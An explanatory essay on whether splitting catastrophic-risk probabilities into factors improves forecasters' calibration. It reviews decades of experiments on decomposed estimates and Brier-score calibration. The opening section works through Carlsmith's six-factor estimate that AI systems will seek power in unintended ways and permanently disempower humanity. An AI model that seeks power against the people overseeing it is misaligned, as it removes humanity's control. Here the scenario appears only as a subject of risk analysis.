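# Whether breaking catastrophic-risk probabilities into factors improves expert calibration

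## What a decomposed risk estimate is

A decomposed risk estimate is a probability that a forecaster calculates by splitting a disaster into parts, estimating each part separately and combining the numbers by a stated rule, usually multiplication. Forecasters use decomposition mostly for events that have never happened and so have no frequency to look up. One example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report first made public in April 2021. It estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, take it from humanity permanently and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value human civilisation could realistically achieve. The report breaks this scenario into six statements. After the first, each percentage below is a conditional probability, meaning the probability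 that a statement is true given that all the statements above it are true.

| Factor (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would allow | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
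| Building versions that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

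The six parts are the factors, and the 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%, is the recomposed estimate. If he had simply asked himself how likely such a catastrophe is and written down a number, that would have been a direct estimate. He added that he would probably raise the 5% by a percentage point or two to allow for scenarios that do not fit all six statements. In May 2022 he attached a note that put his overall probability above 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future, but he gave no end date, so that figure is not an estimate of the risk by 2070.

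### The product rule

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. Take two events A and B, where A has some chance of happening. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B happens as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For a third event C, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same step again:

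P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain extends to any number of events. With each conditional probability written out as a fraction, every numerator cancels the denominator after it, and only the probability that all the events happen is left. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the events are independent, and nothing in it is an approximation. Given the right conditional probabilities, a chain of three factors and a chain of thirty both return exactly the right answer. Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three factors, at 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is 4.6%. (He tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so the agreement with the longer chain is not independent support for either.)

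If the result is wrong, the error is in the choice of factors, their values or the way the forecaster combined them.

A chain of factors can leave out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. It gives only the probability that the catastrophe happens with all the statements true, while the full probability also includes cases where at least one is false. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates built on his premises lower bounds. He gives the example of someone building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

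An error in one factor changes the product by the same proportion. If the right figure for Carlsmith's third factor were 80% instead of 40%, the product would double to a little over 10%.

Faulty combination usually means multiplying probabilities without conditioning each one on the earlier events. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails in 10% of emergencies. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if floods cause many of the failures, the backup might fail in half the cases where the main safeguard does, and the correct product would be 10% times 50%, or 5%. The product rule still holds, but the 1% estimate uses P(B), the backup's overall failure rate, instead of P(B | A), its failure rate when the main safeguard has failed.

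### Three forms of the procedure

The simplest form is the Fermi estimate, which approximates an unknown quantity by multiplying a few others that are easier to guess. In an invented example, 200 laboratories work with a dangerous virus, each has one escape per thousand years of operation, and 2% of escapes start an epidemic. The expected number of epidemics is then 200 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.004 a year. This is a rate, but when it is small it nearly equals the probability of at least one epidemic in a year. The approximation fails for large rates, since a rate of two a year cannot be a probability of 200%.

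Carlsmith's table is the second form, a chain of conditional probabilities with a single number for each factor. In a related method, the forecaster divides the possible circumstances into cases, multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of the outcome in that case, and adds the results. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and traces the general idea of splitting hard problems to Howard Raiffa's 1968 book on decision analysis. The paper also reports that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider it a key element in the success of superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments. A chain of conditional probabilities is one path through such a tree of cases, and Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two represents the other paths.

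The third form, Monte Carlo simulation, uses a range for each factor. A computer draws a random value from each range, combines the draws, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the result. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind. Each has four types of factor: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated a central value and a confidence interval for each factor, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The team then fitted a distribution to each answer, sampled across all the factors for each expert separately, and pooled the results into one distribution of yearly economic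 damage. The team also experimented with using language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Carlsmith also multiplied low values for all his factors, which gave about 1%, and then high values, which gave about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed this range somewhat, though he warned that the sampling missed certain correlations between the factors.

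### Calibration, coverage and neighbouring virtues

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) treats calibration as a natural minimal requirement.

A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. In a hypothetical example, twenty chemical plants operate for a decade, and two of them have a serious accident. Ann gives every plant a 10% chance of an accident. Bob gives 50% to four plants, including the two that have accidents, and 0% to the other sixteen. Carol gives 60% to the two plants that have accidents and 5% to the other eighteen. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy here, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an accident is coded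 1, no accident is coded 0, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Carol | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.018 |

The two middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score. Calibration error measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the accident frequencies in each group of plants that received the same forecast. Resolution measures how far those group frequencies are from the overall frequency of 10%. The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus a constant that depends only on how common accidents are, here 0.09. Ann is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one plant from another. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), whose title refers to splitting scores, not forecasts, has the same result for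 any forecaster who ignores everything specific to the case, with calibration error and resolution both zero. Carol is badly calibrated, since all the plants she put at 60% had accidents, but she is by far the most accurate of the three.

For ranges, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. Calibrated 90% ranges have 90% coverage. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) notes that yes-or-no outcomes allow only one clear notion of calibration, whereas numerical outcomes allow many, and coverage is one of the less demanding. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, call the usual coverage checks "relatively weak" because they average over all cases. An expert who knows nothing about ten questions can reach 90% coverage by giving nine ranges wide enough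 to include any possible value and one so narrow that it misses.

Repeatability is a separate property. An estimate is repeatable if the same person, or another person using the same method, would arrive at the same number again. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. That variation is a reason to distrust the estimate, but a stable estimate can still be poor. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) points out that a completely ignorant expert who wants a good Brier score has no reason to answer anything but 50%. Someone who answered 50% for all twenty plants would give perfectly repeatable estimates and score 0.25, much worse than Ann.

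Finally, coherence means that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's six figures but directly estimates a 20% chance that all six statements are true is incoherent, and has to change at least one of the numbers.

People's direct estimates often conflict with their estimates of the underlying factors. Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people about three possible actions by well-known figures, such as Theresa May calling an election within 30 days. For each action, participants estimated the probability that the figure would act, then the lowest chance of success at which the figure would be willing to act, and then the actual chance of success. A direct estimate above 50% is consistent with the other two answers only if the chance of success exceeds that minimum. About 30% of the 288 sets of answers failed this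 test, and nearly two-thirds of the participants failed it at least once. Asking for the direct estimate a second time resolved only a few of the conflicts. Passing the test would not have made anyone calibrated, because six factor estimates can multiply to exactly the overall estimate and still all be too low.

### Testing forecasts of an event that happens once

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of research on the use of expert opinion, follows Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in defining it by how often an event occurs, in the long run, on the occasions when the expert gave it the same probability. This frequency can't be observed for a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation, because there is no long run of such events.

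If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, a forecaster who said 5% will have given that outcome a probability of 95%, and one who said 10% will have given it 90%. The evidence would then favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.06. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the higher forecast two to one, but there may be nobody able to score the forecasts. Even a hundred independent events, each with a true probability of 5%, would typically produce three to seven occurrences. *Learning from Experts* also records an alternative definition from Dennis Lindley, who counted an expert as calibrated if the decision-maker would adopt the expert's opinion as his own. That definition works for a single event, but the decision-maker still has to judge whether the expert is calibrated.

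Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as testing the method on similar tasks with known answers. Gomez and colleagues chose events that would resolve within 30 days and paid participants according to how accurate their forecasts were. They could then compare direct and recomposed estimates using scores from the same family as the Brier score. It is uncertain how far such results apply to catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that ForecastBench, a benchmark comparing human and machine forecasters, has not yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

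Some factors also resolve long before the catastrophe would. People will know by 2070, and perhaps much sooner, whether anyone can build the systems in Carlsmith's first factor, provided they agree on what counts. He concedes that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. The factors that resolve early may also be less contested, since superforecasters who later gave their own figures differed from him most on the last three. A third substitute is the record of fields such as nuclear power, where analysts have used decomposition to calculate accident rates for decades, and those rates can be compared with how often accidents have since occurred.

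### Better calibrated, or easier to inspect

Advocates of decomposition make two claims for it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first claimed benefit of decomposition is that it improves the estimates. Gomez and colleagues give the usual reasoning, which is that a direct estimate forces experts to do elaborate modelling in their heads, and they then use mental shortcuts that introduce bias. Smaller questions, they argue, are simpler and mean more to the people answering them. This is a prediction about forecasts and outcomes, so an experiment can refute it.

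The second claim is that decomposition makes an estimate transparent, so that other people can see how it was reached and dispute each part. Murray and colleagues hope that published figures will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Carlsmith similarly offered his probabilities as a way of communicating his best guesses and "facilitating productive disagreement". He asked readers to treat them as very tentative, and invited anyone with a different forecast of AI progress to replace his 65% with their own. He did not claim that multiplying six numbers had made his answer more accurate, and he listed several ways in which the method might have biased it.

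A transparent estimate is not necessarily accurate, since every factor in a published table may be wrong. An estimate may also be accurate but opaque, as when a forecaster with an excellent record gives a single number and no reasons. Carlsmith's own estimate became less transparent when he revised it. His note of May 2022 raises the total to above 10% but gives no new values for the six factors, so readers can see that the estimate at least doubled but not which factors he changed. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) quote the new total in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk.

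## Deciding whether to decompose: experiments on quantities

People recommended decomposition long before they had much evidence for it. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, searched for experiments on it, found very few, and ran a small one with 151 students at the Wharton School. The five questions were about the number of families in the United States, high-school dropouts in a year, packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year, pounds of tobacco produced in a year, and postcards that pupils had sent in for a local radio contest. About half the students estimated the quantities directly, and the others answered smaller questions that led to the same quantities by simple arithmetic.

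None of these quantities is a probability, but each has a known answer, so the researchers could score both methods against the truth.

For the film question, students in the decomposition group estimated the US population, the size of the average family, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those families whose camera was a Polaroid, the packs of film each Polaroid owner used in a year, and the percentage of that film that was colour. Suppose a student answered 200 million, 4, 70%, 20%, 6 and 60%. Dividing the population by the family size gives 50 million families, and the rest is multiplication:

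50 million × 0.70 × 0.20 × 6 × 0.60 = 25.2 million packs

The true figure was 51 million. The error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the true figure divided by the smaller, here 51 / 25.2, or about 2. A perfect answer scores 1, and answers of double and half the true figure both score 2. The ratio has no units, so it can be compared across the questions on film, tobacco and postcards. In the first group of students, the median error ratio on the film question was 2.1 with decomposition and 21.1 without. A ratio of 21.1 corresponds to an answer of about 2.4 million or 1.1 billion.

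The researchers tested three groups and made 13 comparisons. Decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine of them and less accurate in only one, by a trivial margin. It also prevented many very large errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the recomposed ones. Decomposition tended to help more on harder questions. Students already knew roughly how many families there were, and decomposition barely changed their accuracy. On the postcard question, the median error ratio fell from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another.

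An estimate that is off by a factor of 148 is still terrible. The true number of postcards was 66.5 million. If 5% of the roughly five million people in the area were in high school, and all of them took part, each would have had to write about 270 cards, which few people would guess. Decomposition had moved most of the difficulty into a single factor, the number of cards per participant.

The benefit also varied widely between groups. The median error ratio for direct estimates of tobacco was 103 in the first group, 18 in the second and 9 in the third, while the recomposed estimates stayed between about 2 and 7. The researchers told the third group to use the full 15 minutes, but they also reworded the questions and reversed their order. Part of the apparent benefit of decomposition might come from making people think for longer, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect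 of decomposition itself.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, varied how much help people received in estimating 16 quantities, such as the number of people US hospitals employ. One group estimated every factor and followed instructions for combining them. A second estimated the same factors but worked out the final answer without instructions. A third listed and estimated their own factors, a fourth only listed factors, and a fifth had no help. In general, people given more structure were more accurate and agreed more with one another.

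### Very large numbers and ordinary ones

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that these results depended on the kind of question. Many of the answers were enormous numbers that few people know. They reasoned that someone with no feel for such a number guesses one that sounds more reasonable but is too small. Decomposition avoids this by building the answer from numbers of a more familiar size. It should not help with large numbers that people already know, such as the distance from the Earth to the sun.

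MacGregor and Armstrong first sorted the problems from the earlier experiments by how large and uncertain their answers were. On six problems from the 1988 experiment with very large, uncertain answers, such as the amount of mail that post offices handle, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for recomposed ones. On five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, the ratio was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for recomposed ones. These ratios describe group averages, in which one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, so most individuals would have done worse. They chose the dividing line partly because it split the problems roughly evenly, which makes the sorting weak evidence by itself.

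They then ran a new experiment, with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. It had ten problems and produced 1,078 estimates. The researchers assigned each person at random to direct estimation or decomposition. The table gives the average error ratio for individuals on each problem. (The average is a geometric mean, which suits ratios because one wild answer has less influence on it.)

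| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, recomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
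| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities. The median improvement was about 4-fold, measured by dividing the direct estimate's error ratio by the recomposed estimate's. The improvement was 50-fold for car accidents, 20-fold for area, about 7-fold for wheat, and less than 2-fold for trousers and shoes. Only the gains for car accidents, area and wheat were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the improvement as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the recomposed error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median of the six differences, 19.78. The ratio therefore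 typically fell by about 20 rather than to a twentieth of its former size.

On the four smaller quantities, the median error ratio rose by 4.58 with decomposition. Most of the evidence of harm comes from the question on Argentine immigration, where decomposition made estimates significantly worse. It made estimates of the coin significantly better, and the worse estimates for presidents and bank failures could be due to chance.

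The direct estimates of car accidents fit the theory well. The middle half of them ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, but the true number was 24.1 million. People agreed fairly closely on a number that was far too small, and decomposition raised it. But the average error of 1.9 reported for the recomposed estimates is probably too low. According to the paper's quartiles, a quarter of those estimates were at least 20 times too low and another quarter were at least 2.6 times too high. The average error would then be at least about 2.5, even if all the other estimates were exactly right. One of the published numbers must be wrong, though even an average error of 5 would be far better than the 93 for direct estimates.

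For Argentine immigration, the direct estimates were much closer to the truth. The middle half of them ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the true value was 2,800. The middle half of the recomposed estimates ran from 4,000 to about 550,000. The decomposition used the population of the United States, a nine-digit number, to reach a four-digit answer, so the other factors together had to reduce that population to about one person in 90,000. People have little feel for fractions that small. The median participant was also wrong about the population by a factor of two, which surprised the researchers, but that explains only a small part of a 47-fold error. The factors were as hard to estimate as the target. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that people disagreed about each factor just as much, and that the errors in the factors were not independent.

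Decomposition also tended to push answers upwards. In eight of the ten problems, both the lower and upper quartiles of the estimates were higher with decomposition than without it. This corrected the estimates of car accidents and area, which had been much too low, but worsened those of Argentine immigration, which had mostly been too high already. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from an upward bias that happened to suit large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong did not test this explanation, and ten problems are too few to establish it.

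### Conditions for decomposing

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for decomposition to work well. The target should be hard to estimate directly. The relative error in each factor should be smaller than the relative error in a direct estimate of the target. The errors in the factors should not be strongly positively correlated, as they would be if people who overestimate one factor tended to overestimate the others too.

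They illustrate the last condition with two factors that are each 20% too high. The product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the right answer, an error of 44%. If one factor were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product would be 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times the right answer, an error of 4%. In 1975, Armstrong and his co-authors had expected errors in the parts to offset one another in this way. Such cancellation can't be relied on when the same mistaken belief affects several factors.

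For six of the ten problems, MacGregor and Armstrong measured how much people disagreed about each factor, as a rough guide to how hard it was to estimate. Of these, only the wheat problem had both a very uncertain target and factors that were easier to estimate, and decomposition worked well on it. The coin and president problems also had easier factors, but people could already estimate the targets well, so there was little to gain. For *TV Guide*, bank failures and Argentine immigration, the factors were no easier than the target, and all three recomposed estimates were worse than the direct ones.

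The paper turns these conditions into a procedure. An analyst first asks people how much they know about the target. If they are unsure, the analyst collects direct estimates from about 20 people and checks whether the highest quarter of the answers averages seven digits or more. If it does, the analyst compares how widely people disagree about the target, each factor and the recomposed estimate, and keeps the direct estimate if it produces the least disagreement.

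That last check can fail badly, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Estimates of car accidents were more spread out with decomposition than without it, so on the published figures the procedure would have chosen the direct estimate, which had an error ratio of 93. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, where the check is tempting because disagreement is easy to measure even when the truth is unknown.

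A later review, MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), similarly recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or quantities in unfamiliar units, and only when people can estimate the factors more accurately or more confidently than the target. It warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. It also advises collecting several estimates and, where possible, breaking the same problem down in several ways and reconciling the results. For example, someone might estimate car accidents once from the number of drivers and again from insurance claims. If the two answers differed by a factor of 50, at least one calculation would contain a serious mistake.

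### Weaknesses in the evidence

The participants in the 1975 experiment were all students, and those in the 1994 experiment had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. None were specialists in the quantities they estimated. Decomposition might be more useful to experts because they might know the factors much better than students do, but they might also know the target well enough not to need it. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

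Most of the questions were also about facts that had already been counted and published in an almanac or yearbook. Participants had to recall or infer things about the present or recent past, whereas a forecaster of catastrophes has to estimate how likely future events are, sometimes assuming that other unprecedented events have already happened. The film question has a similar structure, because the percentage of camera-owning families with a Polaroid is a proportion within a subgroup, like a conditional probability. But people in 1970 could draw on their experience of families with cameras.

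The experimenters also chose the factors. In 1975, two of the authors and another professor deliberately picked parts about which people had relatively good general information, so the second condition was partly met before any student saw the questions. In a small side test, 11 students who made their own decompositions did worse on both problems than 11 who used the researchers' version, though the differences were not statistically significant. According to the abstract of the 1988 study, its results are hard to generalise because in real situations the estimator has to devise the decomposition.

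In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build their own decompositions and use them to check an answer the researchers had supplied. People could learn to build complete and useful decompositions, but a false belief about a fact used in the calculation could seriously bias the result.

Another problem is that MacGregor and Armstrong changed their definition of an extreme number from more than seven digits to seven or more after reanalysing the earlier data. The area of the United States, which has exactly seven digits, produced one of the largest gains in the new experiment, and it would have counted as an ordinary quantity under the original definition. The median fall in the error ratio for extreme quantities would then have been 7.4 instead of 19.8, and the median rise for ordinary quantities would have been 0.1 instead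 of 4.6. Decomposition would still have looked better for large numbers, but there would have been almost no evidence that it harms estimates of ordinary ones.

The number of digits also depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches, but changing the unit doesn't change how well anyone knows the distance. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that they did not solve this problem, though they note that some quantities can't sensibly be rescaled.

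Later summaries add less evidence than they seem to. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) reports that MacGregor's 2001 review covered three experimental studies with 31 problems, and that decomposition reduced the median error ratios by 36%, 50% and 67%. The 1975, 1988 and 1994 experiments also had 31 problems in total (5, 16 and 10), so these percentages probably describe the same data. They indicate a more modest benefit, since even a 67% reduction only cuts the error ratio to a third, which is much less than a 20-fold improvement.

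Finally, a smaller error ratio is not the same as better calibration. The 1994 experiment asked people how likely their estimates were to be within 10% of the truth. People who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and were 10.9% of the time, while those who decomposed expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Overconfidence therefore fell from 28 to 23.6 percentage points, entirely because people who decomposed were less confident, as they were within 10% no more often.

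### Very small probabilities

MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to make the opposite mistake with very small numbers and guess too high. In a footnote, they suggest that a tiny number could also count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million. They did not test this; the smallest true value among their ten problems was 3.71, the circumference of the coin in inches.

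If they are right about why people misjudge large numbers, decomposition could help here as well. Someone who has no sense of what one in 100 million means might answer one in 100,000, and be wrong by a factor of 1,000. They could instead estimate how many Americans die of botulism each year and divide by the population. In a country of about 260 million people, a risk of one in 100 million corresponds to only two or three deaths a year, which is easier to think about. This works because botulism deaths have already happened and been counted.

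For a catastrophe with no precedent, the factors would have to be probabilities too. A forecaster could reach one in 100 million by multiplying four factors of 1%. Each factor is easier to imagine than the product, but not necessarily easier to estimate accurately. If the true value of each were 1% and the forecaster put each at 3%, the result would be 81 times too high. The Argentine immigration problem is the closest these experiments come to a chain ending in a very small fraction, and most of its recomposed estimates were too high. If direct estimates of tiny probabilities are also too high, as MacGregor and Armstrong expected, decomposition might produce the same error instead of correcting it.

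Many estimates of catastrophic risk are not tiny in this sense. Carlsmith's, for example, is 5%. If that figure were correct, the largest possible overestimate, 100%, would be too high by a factor of 20, which is smaller than the errors people made about car accidents. These experiments support decomposition more naturally for a risk of one in ten million a year than for a 5% risk over several decades. In either case, the forecaster still needs factors that are easier to estimate than the catastrophe itself.

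## Deciding whether to decompose: experiments on calibration

The experiments on quantities mostly measured how close people's estimates came to the truth, not whether people knew how close they were. To test whether decomposition improves calibration, researchers have to collect probabilities or ranges both directly and in parts, then check both sets against what turned out to be true. Few researchers have done this, and their results conflict.

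### Forecasts of real events

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, asked 36 students to forecast events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. The students estimated simple probabilities, conditional probabilities and compound ones, such as the probability that two events would both happen or that at least one of them would. The researchers then calculated the compound probabilities from the students' simple and conditional estimates.

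Suppose a student gave the pound a 20% chance of falling below a dollar, and interest rates a 50% chance of rising if it did. (The question about interest rates is invented.) Multiplying these gives a recomposed probability of 10% for both events. If asked directly for the probability of both, the student might have said 25%, which is incoherent because two events can't be more likely together than either is alone.

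Recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than direct ones, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. The students' direct forecasts of compound events were about as good as their forecasts of simple events, which helps to explain this result, because the case for decomposition assumes that people judge simple events better. The researchers had expected a difference and took its absence as evidence against the "divide-and-conquer" rationale.

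The response format mattered more. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated when they gave percentages than when they gave odds.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain the appeal of decomposition with a pack of cards. The probability of drawing two aces in a row is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. Most people could work out each fraction, but few could guess the product. If people go wrong mainly in combining probabilities, a calculator fixes the problem. But a student estimating the chance that the pound will fall can't work out the factors by counting, as one can with aces. The student has to guess both factors, and any mistakes in them carry through to the answer.

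Recomposition makes a set of probabilities coherent, because the compound figures are calculated from the others. But the students with more coherent forecasts in the 1988 experiment were not significantly better calibrated, and a 1994 study by Wright and other colleagues found no relationship between coherence and calibration either. Wright, Bolger and Rowe compare coherence to the reliability of a measuring instrument, which can be consistently wrong, like a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long.

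They nevertheless recommend coherence as a fallback. If a forecaster has never had feedback on similar judgements, and the events are too far in the future for anyone to check, they argue that an analyst can only make the probabilities consistent. Most catastrophic risks meet both conditions. But the evidence they present gives no reason to expect consistent probabilities to be better calibrated.

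The experiment was limited by its use of untrained students and its sample of 36, which is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Wright, Bolger and Rowe suggest that the students may have thought about the events differently from the experimenters, so the imposed parts were no easier for them to judge. They advise letting people break a problem down in their own way.

### Ranges for uncertain quantities

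Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, tested that advice, though on almanac quantities instead of future events. They asked people for five percentiles of a probability distribution for each quantity, from the 1st (a value the person thought the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below) to the 99th. Some people estimated these percentiles directly. Others estimated them for the parts of a decomposition the experimenters had written, then combined them by the experimenters' rule. A third group devised their own parts and rule.

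Decomposition had no significant effect on calibration or on the accuracy of the central estimates. People's own decompositions did no better or worse than the experimenters', so a mismatch between the experimenters' decompositions and how people think is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit, at least for quantities like these.

Decomposition did change the direction of the errors, which a count of misses alone would not show. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and the truth often lay above their 99th percentile. With either kind of decomposition, they tended to guess too high, and the truth often lay below their 1st percentile. For example, if the true number of car accidents in a year were 24 million, someone's direct range of 200,000 to 8 million would be too low, and their recomposed range of 40 million to 900 million would be too high.

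MacGregor and Armstrong saw a similar upward shift in most of their problems. This makes it more likely that decomposing large quantities causes the shift, rather than a quirk of one set of questions.

In the same year, Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) reported the opposite result in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*. Their recomposed ranges were much better calibrated than the direct ones. But their experiment had only three target quantities, which may be the most important difference between the experiments.

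With so few targets, adding participants doesn't help much. If sixty people each give ranges for three quantities, there are 180 ranges but only three true values for them to capture. People who share a false impression of a quantity will all miss it, and a decomposition that happens to correct that impression will lead most of them to capture it. If people tended to underestimate all three quantities and decomposition raised their answers by about the right amount, coverage would improve greatly. The same increase would reduce coverage for a quantity that people already overestimate, as most of MacGregor and Armstrong's participants did with immigration from Argentina.

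Other differences could have contributed. Good decompositions are easier to find for three quantities than for a long list. The rule for combining ranges also affects the width of the final range, as Carlsmith found when sampling narrowed his. Wider ranges contain the true value more often even if the person's judgement has not improved.

Henrion and colleagues' result is the more informative of the two because they recorded whether each surprise fell above or below the range and found a pattern that could explain both outcomes. A better test would use many quantities, including plenty that people overestimate when asked directly. If decomposition improved coverage for those too, the improvement could not be due to decomposition pushing estimates upward.

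### Averaging over cases

The most encouraging evidence concerns the related method of dividing the circumstances into cases, which researchers call conditioned assessment. In its simplest version, a forecaster estimates how likely a related event is, and then estimates the probability of the target with and without it. The recomposed estimate is a weighted average:

P(T) = P(C) × P(T | C) + P(not C) × P(T | not C)

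Suppose the target event T is a government losing the next election, and the related event C is a recession. A forecaster might put the chance of a recession at 50%, the chance of defeat after a recession at 60%, and the chance of defeat without one at 20%. The recomposed estimate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, compared the random error in a direct probability estimate with the random error in an estimate recomposed from separate answers. They used a measurement model from psychology that treats a test score as a stable underlying value plus random error. Here the stable value is the person's settled opinion, and the random error is the part of the answer that would differ if the person answered again on another day. The researchers derived a formula for the random error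 in the recomposed estimate from the properties of the separate answers.

Errors in a forecaster's answers can partly cancel when the answers are combined. Suppose the forecaster's settled opinion is that a recession has a 50% chance of happening, and that the chance of election defeat is 60% after a recession and 20% without one. Together these imply a 40% chance of defeat. If today the forecaster answers 70% instead of 60% and 15% instead of 20%, the combined estimate is 42.5%, which is off by only 2.5 points even though the two answers were off by ten and five.

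Suppose that each of a forecaster's answers has an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten points. A direct estimate would then typically be off by ten points. The recomposed estimate would typically be off by about seven points if the forecaster knew the chance of a recession exactly, and by about eight if they had to estimate that too. Decomposition would therefore reduce the typical error modestly, by about two or three points.

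The benefit of decomposing can also disappear. If a recession raised the chance of defeat to 90% and its absence lowered it to 10%, the recomposed estimate would typically be off by about eleven points, slightly worse than the direct one. The election would then depend so heavily on the economy that most of any error in the chance of a recession, which is also hard to estimate, would carry over into the answer.

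Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, studied this choice of related events more generally. Their model covers quantities as well as probabilities, and gives conditions under which decomposition beats a direct estimate and under which a more informative set of cases beats a less informative one. If the forecaster can estimate the probabilities of the cases reasonably precisely, their results closely resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups, samples each one and weights the results by group size. A forecaster has to estimate these weights, such as the chance of a recession, whereas a pollster can usually look them up in a census.

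Multiplying along a chain affects random error differently. In the table below, each estimate has an independent random error, typically 20% of its value. The middle column assumes that the forecaster knows the cases are equally likely and that the target is equally probable in each.

| Number of estimates | Typical error of the average over cases | Typical error of the product of a chain |
|---|---|---|
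| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 4 | 10% | 41% |
| 6 | 8% | 52% |

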